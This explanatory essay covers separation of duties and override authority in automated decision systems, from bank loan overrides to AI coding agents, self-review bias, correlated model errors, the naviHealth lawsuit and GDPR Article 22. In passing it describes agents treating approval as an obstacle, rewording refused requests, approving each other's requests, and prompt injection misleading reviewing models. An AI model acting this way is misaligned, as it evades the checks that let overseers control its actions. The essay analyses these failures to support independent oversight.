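# Separation of Duties and Override Authority in Automated Decision Systems

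## Decisions, overrides and the division of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out all the steps of a sensitive operation. Banks and accountants have long applied it to payments and loans, and security engineers apply it to computer systems. It is also relevant to automated decision systems, which are software that makes or carries out decisions with little or no human judgement in the individual case. Examples include credit scoring programs, benefit eligibility systems, and AI agents, which act on a computer through tools such as a command line. All of these systems make mistakes and encounter cases their designers did not foresee, so someone will eventually want to depart from a system's decision. An override is an authorised departure in one case, and override authority is the recognised power to make an override take effect.

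Suppose an applicant asks a bank for a loan of $12,000. The bank lends automatically to anyone who scores 660 or more, but its scoring system gives this applicant 648 and declines the application. A loan officer looks at the file and finds a letter in which a former creditor confirms that a default on the applicant's credit report was the creditor's own mistake. The scoring system never had that letter. The loan officer requests an override and attaches the letter. A second officer reads the request and approves a loan of $12,000, which the system books. Some months later, an auditor checks the record to see who requested the override, who approved it, on what grounds, and whether the bank paid out the amount approved.

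American bank examiners have standard terms for such cases, set out in the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) of the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. The manual's chapters on underwriting and scoring date from March 2007. A low-side override is a loan to someone who falls below the system's criteria. A high-side override is a refusal of someone the system would have approved, generally because the bank has learned something unfavourable about the applicant. The FDIC also classifies overrides by their grounds. An informational override rests on facts that the scoring left out, such as the creditor's letter. An intuitional override rests on a manager's judgement rather than the model's score. A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for a certain type of application, so one policy override can cover many decisions.

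### Three kinds of change

The bank could have got the same $12,000 to the same applicant by overriding the one decision, granting a standing exception, or changing the rule. The choice would make no noticeable difference to this applicant, but it would to the next person who scored 648.

After an override, the system still declines the next applicant with 648 points. Under a standing exception, the bank might agree with a furniture store to lend to the store's customers from 640 points upwards, while keeping the cut-off at 660 for everyone else. The next applicant then gets the loan only if they are a customer of that store. If the bank instead lowers its general cut-off to 640, it has made a rule change, and everyone with 648 points gets credit without an officer reviewing the file.

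Overriding a decision about one applicant and changing the cut-off require different evidence. In the manual's chapter on scoring, the FDIC (2024) describes how a bank's management picks a cut-off by weighing the extra revenue from approving more people against the cost of the extra bad accounts. The creditor's letter is good evidence about one applicant but doesn't bear on that trade-off, so being right about the applicant is not a reason to give an officer authority over the cut-off.

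Standing exceptions cause most of the confusion, because every loan under one looks like an override in the file. Yet nobody judged the individual case. Someone decided in advance for a whole class of future applicants, so whoever grants a standing exception is exercising power over rules and needs the authority for that. (The FDIC's own term "policy exception" is narrower, and means a condition in an approved loan that contravenes the bank's policy.)

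The FDIC defines the low-side override rate as the share of applicants below the cut-off who received credit. If 400 people score under 660 in a month and officers override 12 of those decisions, the rate is 12/400, or 3%. If another 100 of the 400 are furniture store customers who receive credit under the arrangement, the rate rises to 112/400, or 28%, while the policy document still gives the cut-off as 660. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides "is equivalent to having no cut-off score" and leaves management unable to measure whether the scoring works. The agency does accept a temporary rise for business reasons, such as while a bank gains confidence in a new system.

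Overrides can properly lead to a rule change if someone decides to make it. The FDIC expects banks to track exceptions individually and in total, since loans that look harmless one at a time can together add considerable risk. If there are many exceptions, management may reconsider the policy, and examiners then assess how the revision affects the bank's risk. Having no exceptions is also a warning sign, because the policy may be too general to set any clear limit.

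A rule change is harder to catch when nobody presents it as one. A bank may change its lending without changing its minimum score, by raising credit limits or sending more of its offers to people in lower score bands. Examiners therefore look for a complete log of underwriting changes. The FDIC also wants controls that let only approved parties alter a scoring model's code, because improper alterations can bypass risk limits or disguise losses.

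Developers who use AI coding agents face the same choice. Suppose a security policy stops an agent from deleting a folder. The developer can allow that one deletion, give the agent lasting permission to delete anything in the project, or edit the policy. A developer clicking quickly through prompts can easily grant the lasting permission when they meant to allow only one deletion.

Authority over rules also comes in layers. In their 1975 tutorial on computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a user can reach a file, one must check whether the user has access now, then whether the user can change who has access, then whether the user can change who may make that change, and so on. For example, a loan officer who lacks override authority but can edit the bank's list of approvers has that authority in practice.

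### Four duties

The lending case divides the work among four parties. The requester proposes a change, the approver authorises it, the executor carries it out, and the auditor checks the record afterwards.

The loan officer who requests approval argues for the applicant and may be biased, perhaps because the officer has met the applicant or earns a commission on new loans. That is tolerable as long as someone else decides. The second officer probably knows less about the applicant, but is independent and has recognised authority to approve or refuse the loan.

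The executor should have no discretion. In the example, the executor is the same system that declined the application, which is harmless as long as it books exactly the $12,000 that the second officer approved for this applicant. Software can enforce this by requiring an approval credential, a verifiable record that a named approver authorised one exact change. The auditor comes last and depends on a record that the other parties cannot rewrite.

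The same division can govern an AI agent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) places four roles between a large language model (LLM) and the operating system. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate checks each one against a written policy, an executor runs only the actions the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is a program, so an approver need not be human, but it must be separate from the agent whose actions it approves.

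The distinction between information about a decision and authority over it applies to all four duties. The loan officer holds the best information in the case, the creditor's letter, but cannot approve the loan. A credit analyst who reads the file and writes that the request looks sound has given an assessment, which is an opinion on whether to approve and does not count as approval. The auditor may read every override the bank has made but cannot change any of them. Computer systems have long made this distinction in their permissions, and Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary illustrates the word "permission" with the contrast between being allowed to read data and being allowed to write it.

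The override history also counts as information. It records who requested each past override, who approved it, why, and what followed. If the bank has approved forty requests that relied on letters like this one, and the borrowers repaid, the second officer has good reason to view the forty-first favorably, but that request still needs its own approval.

Language models can fail to distinguish a request from an approval, even under explicit instructions. Jing gave three models a system prompt, the standing text that governs a model's behaviour, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. One model treated the request "please execute this" as approval and permitted every dangerous operation in the test.

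### Where the idea comes from

Separating duties is a practice centuries older than computers. In accounting, it was called double control. The clerk who handles the cash does not also keep the ledger, so a clerk who steals needs an accomplice or leaves a mismatch that someone can find. Governments have used the practice too. Jing's design is named after the Three Departments of imperial China, in which the Secretariat drafted, the Chancellery reviewed, and the Department of State Affairs executed.

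In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of the principle for computing, which they called "separation of privilege", and credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance in 1973. They wrote that, where feasible, a protection mechanism should need two keys to unlock it. Different people, organisations or programs can then hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the lock. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. Protection against accidents matters because a second officer can catch a mistyped loan amount as well as a bribe. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principle as a warning to designers and said it was not an absolute rule.

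Two-key control protects a single act, but businesses more often divide a process into steps and give the steps to different people. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought this practice into computer security in a 1987 paper. Military security policy had concentrated on who may read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that a business worries more about whether its records are correct, and that it protects them by letting staff change important data only through approved procedures and by preventing any one person from controlling a whole transaction. In October 1987, four professional and government bodies sponsored a workshop to respond to the paper, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

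Today the standard statement of the rule is control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access permissions that support the separation. NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organisation. The stated aim is only to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", since two officers who conspire can still push a bad loan through.

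NIST does name one pair of jobs to separate, saying that the security staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a reason for this decades earlier, observing that a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the stored records of tampering. NIST left AC-5 unchanged when it updated the catalogue in August 2025.

### Accounts and principals

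According to NIST, organisations enforce AC-5 through account management, access control and identity management. In practice, software compares accounts. An account is an identity that a computer system recognises, such as a login, and the principal is the person or program that acts through it. The bank wants to know that the request and the approval came from different principals, but its software can verify that the accounts were different.

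The number of accounts used in a decision does not establish how many people took part. A loan officer who has learned the second officer's password can file a request from one account and approve it from the other, and the software will not detect it. If five people share one branch login, the record cannot show which of them acted. NIST acknowledges that a related control, which limits simultaneous sessions on an account, does not address one user who works through several accounts.

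Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" in another sense, to mean the identifier that is accountable within the system, which is closer to an account. They knew that identifiers and people do not match one to one. A person might keep two identifiers, to do ordinary work under the one that has no access to valuable data, and a committee might have one that its members can use only together.

They also contrasted a guard who checks visitors' names against a list with one who checks only that each visitor holds a valid ticket. The second guard doesn't know how a visitor got the ticket, so accountability "can be difficult to pinpoint". The access tokens that people give AI agents work much like those tickets.

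When people did the typing, a mismatch between the name in the log and whoever acted came mostly from misconduct or sloppy habits. With agents, it can be part of normal work. A developer starts a coding agent, the agent acts with the developer's credentials, and the log records both their actions under the developer's name.

The bank could also lose its second check if each officer lets an AI assistant work through the day's queue from the officer's own account. The loan officer's assistant files the override request, and the second officer's assistant reads and approves it. The record shows two names and two accounts, but no person has considered the loan. Whether two running copies of one model count as one principal or two is debatable, but it matters more to the bank that a forged letter from a creditor that deceives one copy is likely to deceive the other. The second approval was supposed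 to prevent a single deception from being enough to get an override through.

Two agents can also approve each other's requests. Jing quotes an industry analysis which argues that separation of duties works among humans because people cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can do so by routing them through one another. Jing excluded collusion among agents from the experiments, so they do not measure how often it would happen. Giving every agent its own account would at least show in the log which actions were the agent's and which were the officer's, but it would not make two agents independent if the same person instructs both.

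## Why a system should not authorise changes to its own decisions

The bank in the loan example could save the second officer's time by letting its scoring system approve overrides itself. The loan officer would upload the creditor's letter, and the system would read it and either book the $12,000 or decline again. A modern language model can read such a letter and would probably reach the right answer within seconds most of the time.

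There are four independent arguments against letting a system authorise changes to its own decisions. First, a system that reviews its own decision tends to repeat its errors. Second, a system built to finish a task has an incentive to treat approval as an obstacle. Third, a single fault or attack can compromise both the request and the approval. Fourth, when a system approves its own decision, nobody can be held accountable for it.

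### Repeated errors

The value of an approver comes down to a multiplication:

*harmful changes that take effect = harmful changes proposed × share the approver misses*

Suppose a bank's system proposes 1,000 overrides in a year, and 50 of them would do harm, perhaps because they rely on a forged letter. (All figures here are invented.) An independent checker who misses 20% of the harmful proposals would let 10 through, while a system that checks its own proposals and misses 80% would let 40 through. In both cases, the bank's records would show an approval next to every change.

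A self-check is at a disadvantage because it applies the same judgement to cases where that judgement has already failed. The system missed the forgery behind each of the 50 harmful proposals, because a forgery it recognised would never have become a proposal. A fixed formula with the same inputs would miss all 50 again, but a language model may catch some because its answers vary from one run to the next.

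Language models correct fewer errors in their own output than in text from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors in both settings and found a shortfall of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the shortfall averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models and that adding the word "Wait" cut it by 89.3%. The models could evidently find these errors but mostly didn't do so unprompted.

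Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models are similarly lenient when they rate the correctness and risk of their own actions. They kept an action fixed and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. Models ranked a working code patch above a broken one about 99% of the time when they rated the patches in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when they rated them in the same reply in which they wrote them. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure was its own. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long working sessions is unknown. Developers can avoid much of this bias by starting a new conversation for the review, even with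 the same model.

Some models also favour their own work over other models' equally bad work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models as judges, using criteria that a program can verify. They counted how often each judge passed an answer on a criterion it had failed. On a coding benchmark, eight of the twelve judges were clearly more lenient with their own failed code than with other models'. The ratio between the two rates ranged from about 1.2 to 20, with GPT-5 the highest. GPT-5's ratio makes its judging look worse than it was, because it judged 97% of all the criteria correctly and so had very few errors to compare. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the bias was statistically clear for only two judges.

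In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suspect that much of this apparent favouritism is confusion. A model that answered a question wrongly may not recognise the right answer, and may choose a wrong one regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model. With that control, only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined stayed statistically significant.

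The case against self-approval still holds despite this criticism, because a confused judge lets the bad change through just as a biased one does. The remedy depends on the cause, however, since having another model do the checking can address favouritism, but that model may be just as confused by a hard case.

### Approval as an obstacle

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, where it can edit certain files but cannot freely use the network. It needs approval to act outside the sandbox. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a mode in which a separate agent gives or refuses that approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why the two agents are separate. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome".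 The reviewing agent only has to decide whether an action should run.

A system can wrongly authorise changes to its own decisions without malice, much as a loan officer on commission can wrongly approve a loan. OpenAI trains Codex to obey its policies, but still leaves the authorisation decision to something other than Codex.

Trębacz and colleagues give this as a reason for their design, but they don't report how often Codex tries to get around a refusal. They monitor for attempts to game the reviewer and stop a session after repeated denials. A limit is sensible because each retry gives a harmful request another chance to be approved. If a checker misses 20% of harmful requests and an agent can reword each refused request twice, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. About 24 of the 50 harmful proposals would then take effect instead of 10. This assumes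 that each verdict is independent, which is too pessimistic for a consistent checker. Language models are not very consistent, though, and Jing found that they often changed their verdict when given the same case again.

The argument applies to agents and, to some extent, to any system that developers tune towards a target such as cases closed per day. It is much weaker for a plain credit score, which is a formula with no task to finish.

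### One fault or one attack

The miss rates so far apply to cases that nobody has chosen to deceive the system. A forger who learns which kind of letter the scoring system accepts can submit only that kind, and the system may then miss nearly every forgery. Under self-approval, there is no second check to catch them.

With language models, an attacker can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the model will read so that it follows them as if they came from its user. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code files that steered models into writing insecure patches, then asked for reviews of the patches from the cases where this worked. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work as when it appeared in a new conversation.

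Jing designs for the worst case, in which the adversary is the agent itself or someone who has taken it over. Such an adversary controls everything the agent writes, including any assessment the agent makes of its own request. A check is useful only if the agent cannot alter it, so Jing puts the policy, the program that applies it and the log beyond the agent's reach.

Ordinary bugs can do the same damage. A system that misreads 12,000 pesos as 12,000 dollars when proposing a loan will repeat the mistake when approving it.

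Separating duties doesn't remove the danger if the parties rely on the same evidence, such as the creditor's letter. A second officer who phones the creditor at a number not taken from the letter adds a source that the forger does not control. Relying on the same evidence also weakens automated reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead their separate reviewing agent into approving commands, and they warn users not to treat it as a guarantee of security.

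### Accountability

Organisations give employees considerable power and rely partly on informal safeguards against its misuse. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) lists professional duties, reputation, career prospects and the threat of penalties. A loan officer who is permitted to approve a doubtful loan may still refuse because they would have to explain the decision later. Some controls carry over to software. Separation of duties, for example, can become an independent approval step. But an agent has no career to lose, and Shajari sees no straightforward equivalent for many of the other safeguards.

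Banks already make automated decisions that no person approved individually, but those decisions follow rules that a person chose. Nobody signed the original refusal at 648 points, but somebody chose the cut-off of 660, and an examiner can ask that person why. Likewise, when an automated gate approves changes under a written policy, the examiner can ask the policy's author. When a system departs from the rule on its own authority, there is no such person to ask. The bank's staff can say only that the system changed its decision, and any explanation the system generates is not independent evidence about its conduct.

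A named approver doesn't guarantee accountability. If a bank manager signs hundreds of overrides an hour without reading them, the bank has someone to blame, but nobody has considered the decisions. The approver needs the time and information to judge each case, and the power to refuse.

Shajari's argument is about institutions and is not backed by experiments on this point. It doesn't depend on miss rates, because even a self-approving system that never made a mistake would leave nobody to question. Better models would therefore not remove this objection.

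### Whether a second model is a second party

The bank could hand approval to another language model whose only job is to judge overrides. This would keep the pressure to finish the task from influencing approvals. How well it would prevent repeated errors depends on how often the two models go wrong on the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have produced agreement a third of the time. In another collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they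 came from different companies.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. The cause hardly matters when one model approves another's decisions, because an error that both models make still gets through. Choosing a different brand doesn't guarantee a different model either. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

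Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what such similarity does to judging. They measured similarity as

*(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means that two models are no more alike than their accuracy would suggest. Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and this held after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was in fact the better one, with 51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test.

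Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They note that their results are correlational and that their similarity measure relies on multiple-choice questions.

#### From correlation to missed changes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula that connects these correlations to the miss rate. If two checkers miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the harmful cases, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

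*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors.

The formula also applies to a proposer and an approver, because a system that proposes a harmful change has failed to recognise the harm. Suppose each, judging alone, would miss the same share *p* of harmful cases. Dividing the formula by *p* gives the share of harmful proposals that the approver also misses, *p + ρ(1 − p)*. The table applies this to the 50 harmful proposals from the example, with *p* = 20%.

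| Correlation of errors | Harmful proposals the approver misses | Harmful changes that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20% | 10 |
| 0.26 | 41% | 20 |
| 0.36 | 49% | 24 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 40 |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 50 |

In the example, the independent checker corresponds to a correlation of 0 and the self-check to 0.75. The values 0.26 and 0.36 are measurements by Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models from five families on true-or-false claims and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. On average, errors correlated at 0.36 between models in the same family and at 0.26 between models from different families.

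Even so, changing the model family made little difference to the share of false claims that both models accepted. The share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The accuracy of each model mattered at least as much as the correlation. The same is true in the bank's example. At a correlation of 0.36, using an approver that alone would miss 10% of harmful cases instead of 20% reduces the number of harmful changes from 24 to 16, while switching to another family reduces it only to 20.

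The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. A bank would therefore learn more from testing the pair it plans to use than from checking that the two models come from different makers. The true correlations may be higher than those measured, because Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims. They note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

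#### Larger panels and other tasks

Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and estimated how many independent votes the panel was equivalent to. For *k* judges with average error correlation *r*, the estimate is *k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)*. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, it comes to 2.18. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from nine independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may reflect a shared reading of ambiguous sentences.

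Models' errors are also correlated on other tasks. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors in numerical estimates, with no distinguishable difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

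The best evidence for using a second model comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They had 37 models solve problems and check solutions, then measured how much more often solutions were right if a checker had accepted them. This gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when the checker came from another model family. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled their own way of solving problems. These results are more encouraging than those of Gorbett and colleagues, perhaps because a whole solution, unlike a bare claim, reflects its author's style of reasoning.

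Review by a second model is therefore better than a self-check, but the improvement is smaller than it would be if the two models made errors independently. It also doesn't add anyone who can be held accountable for the decision. The models in these studies are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. If the trend that Goel and colleagues found has continued, the newest models make even more similar mistakes.

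### Objections

Systems do usefully correct themselves. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's. They suspect that a further self-check adds so little for these models because they have already done the useful checking while solving the problem. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex also finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its refusals.

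The system doesn't need the power to approve changes to do any of this. In terms of the formula, self-correction before a request reduces the number of harmful changes proposed, and a separate approver reduces the share that is approved. The bank can have both, but the gains don't simply multiply, because self-correction removes the easy errors and leaves the approver with the difficult ones.

A more serious objection is that an independent checker delays good changes and wrongly refuses some of them. The formula counts only harmful changes, so a checker that refused everything would score perfectly. In the example, 950 of the 1,000 proposals are good. If the checker wrongly refuses 10% of them, 95 applicants lose loans they should have had, to block 40 harmful changes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful changes are. The other 855 applicants get their loans but have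 to wait.

Delay can also lead people to bypass the safeguard. Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users who grew tired of approval prompts and switched to a mode with no restrictions. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had set the agent to run any command beginning with "python" without approval, which allows it to do almost anything.

Human approvers may be worse than the system at catching harmful proposals. By the same formula, a tired officer who misses 90% of them lets 45 through, five more than the self-check. Trębacz and colleagues mention users who approve commands they don't understand. Approvers' performance varies a great deal, and a bank that puts a person in charge without measuring the result may have gained little. Still, a poor approver is a reason to find a better one or to send that person fewer cases. Returning approval to the system would not remove the pressure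 to finish the task or the exposure to a single attack.

Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents like Codex will one day deserve the same permissions as employees. Banks trust their loan officers but still ask for a second officer to approve an override, so that degree of trust would not by itself justify letting an agent authorise changes to its own decisions.

### Where a system may correct itself

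Requiring a separate approver for everything would be wasteful. A coding agent that notices a mistake in its own draft should fix it, because the file has an earlier version, nobody has used the draft yet, and a person will see the result. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative count of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

Self-correction is easiest to defend when someone can reverse the change completely and little depends on it in the meantime. Both conditions are stricter than they look. A bank can cancel a mistaken loan offer within the hour, but it cannot easily recover money that the borrower has spent. A small change, such as an adjustment to a cut-off, can also be trivial in one case but serious over thousands.

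Someone other than the system also has to decide which changes it may make without approval. If an agent may correct itself whenever the stakes are low, and also judges whether they are low, it has authority over everything it considers minor. Codex's freedom inside the sandbox is acceptable because people set the sandbox's limits and other software enforces them. Those people have in effect approved a class of future actions in advance, and they can answer for that decision.

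Many designers would also let a system change its own decisions without approval if the change makes it more cautious. Shajari describes a trading agent whose authority shrinks automatically when markets behave unlike anything in its tests. It might be restricted to smaller trades or to recommendations only. Although this seems prudent, and waiting for a signature during a crash could be expensive, a client whose agent stops selling halfway through the crash still holds the falling shares.

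A cautious change protects the institution or its funds, but it can harm the person affected. A bank's system that raises its own cut-off from 660 to 680 protects the bank from bad loans, but applicants who score between the two lose access to credit. A benefits system that suspends a payment it flags as doubtful protects public money, but the family may miss the rent. A health insurer's system that withholds approval for a treatment avoids an improper payment, but the patient goes without care.

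Stricter decisions can also add up across organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used language models to rank job applicants, each interviewing the top quarter. When 20 employers chose models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were no doubt unsuited to the job, but similar models also repeat each other's mistaken refusals.

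It isn't always clear whether a change makes a system more cautious. Shajari counts one set of powers as no more permissive than another only if it is no looser in any respect, but many changes are tighter in some respects and looser in others. For example, a moderation system that starts removing more posts exposes users to less abuse but gains more power over what they may say.

Much of this trouble is avoided if the only change a system may make to its own authority is to hand the decision in a doubtful case to a person, provided that the applicant's position stays the same in the meantime. The benefits system would flag the doubtful payment and keep paying until somebody has reviewed it.

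## Who holds the authority to override

Handing a doubtful case to a person helps only if that person can change the outcome. A bank could name its second officer as the approver of overrides, yet the officer might be unable to approve any in practice. The loan software might have no way to enter an override, or the bank might cut the bonus of anyone who tries to make one.

### What the authority consists of

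Real override authority consists of the power to make the change take effect, competence, time, access to the evidence, and protection from punishment for overriding a decision.

The authority to override belongs to whoever can make a change take effect. If an officer agrees to reverse a declined application, but it stays declined until someone in the IT department edits the file, and that person is free not to, then the IT department has the authority and the officer has only given an assessment. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, calls for a reviewer with both the authority and the capability to change the decision. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, adds that the reviewer must actually use the power to examine the result on its merits. Someone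 who handles the paperwork without any say in the decision does not qualify as a reviewer.

Competence depends on the type of decision. A loan officer can judge whether a creditor's letter is credible, but not whether a patient with a broken hip can safely go home.

An officer with a seven-hour day and 60 cases has seven minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, the officer can read 21 of them and must sign the other 39 unread or leave them for the next day. The officer also has to see the creditor's letter itself, since the score of 648 doesn't show the mistake behind it.

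Protection matters because one kind of mistake is more visible than the other. If the officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank can trace the loss to the officer. If the officer wrongly upholds a refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and the bank never learns of the mistake. An officer who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to agree with the system, even without pressure from a manager. The bank can still discipline an officer who approves loans for friends, but it should not penalise honest decisions that turn out badly or set targets for how often officers agree with the system.

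### The naviHealth dispute

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, shows how such a target could leave staff with authority they cannot use in practice. The company's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, software that compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. UnitedHealth used it in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover mostly older people.

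*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the industry, describes the case of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family disagreed with the decision to stop paying and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states, according to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023).

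According to Potter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor said. A case manager with 50 patients projected to stay 20 days each would have 1,000 projected days in total. If the target applied to that total, the manager could grant ten extra days across all 50 patients without missing it, and one patient with an infection could use all ten.

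The complaint also alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% isn't the algorithm's error rate, though people often quote it that way. It does suggest that many patients who never appealed would have won. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials and won more than 80% of those appeals.

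UnitedHealth denies the allegations and says the suit has no merit. When the estate sued, a spokesperson said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and serves as a guide to the care a patient may need. The company said it bases coverage on the government's Medicare criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The main allegation could be true even if this reply is accurate, because a program's output can determine most decisions if the people making them risk their jobs by departing from it. How strictly managers enforced the target is a question of fact for the court.

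In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the breach of contract claims go ahead. The plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the dispute is partly about whether they did. By late September 2026, Potter reports, the plaintiffs had forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information, and the company was still defending the suit. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. Cigna is fighting a case over another system, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. The doctors had the power and competence to override the system, but at that speed they would have had no time to do so.

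### What the law requires

Some laws on automated decisions require a person to make the decision, while others require human involvement only if somebody complains.

The best-known rule on override authority is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. It permits them if a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain human intervention from the organisation, express their point of view, and contest the decision. The organisation therefore holds the override authority and can choose which employee exercises it.

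Thomas Helbing explains that the right to human intervention does not apply if somebody with real power has already reviewed the result. A lender therefore has a reason to say that its staff were involved all along. The EU's Court of Justice limited this defence in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

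The largest test of Article 22 involved Uber. Between 2018 and 2022, the company's software suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud and permanently removed some whose customer ratings stayed low. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The Dutch authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has ended the practice and appealed the fine, and the courts have not yet given a final ruling.

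Britain has moved towards correcting decisions after they are made. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in UK law with rules that generally allow automated decisions, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify what that means. People affected can still obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The EU may also change its rule. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the wider data protection reform in October 2026.

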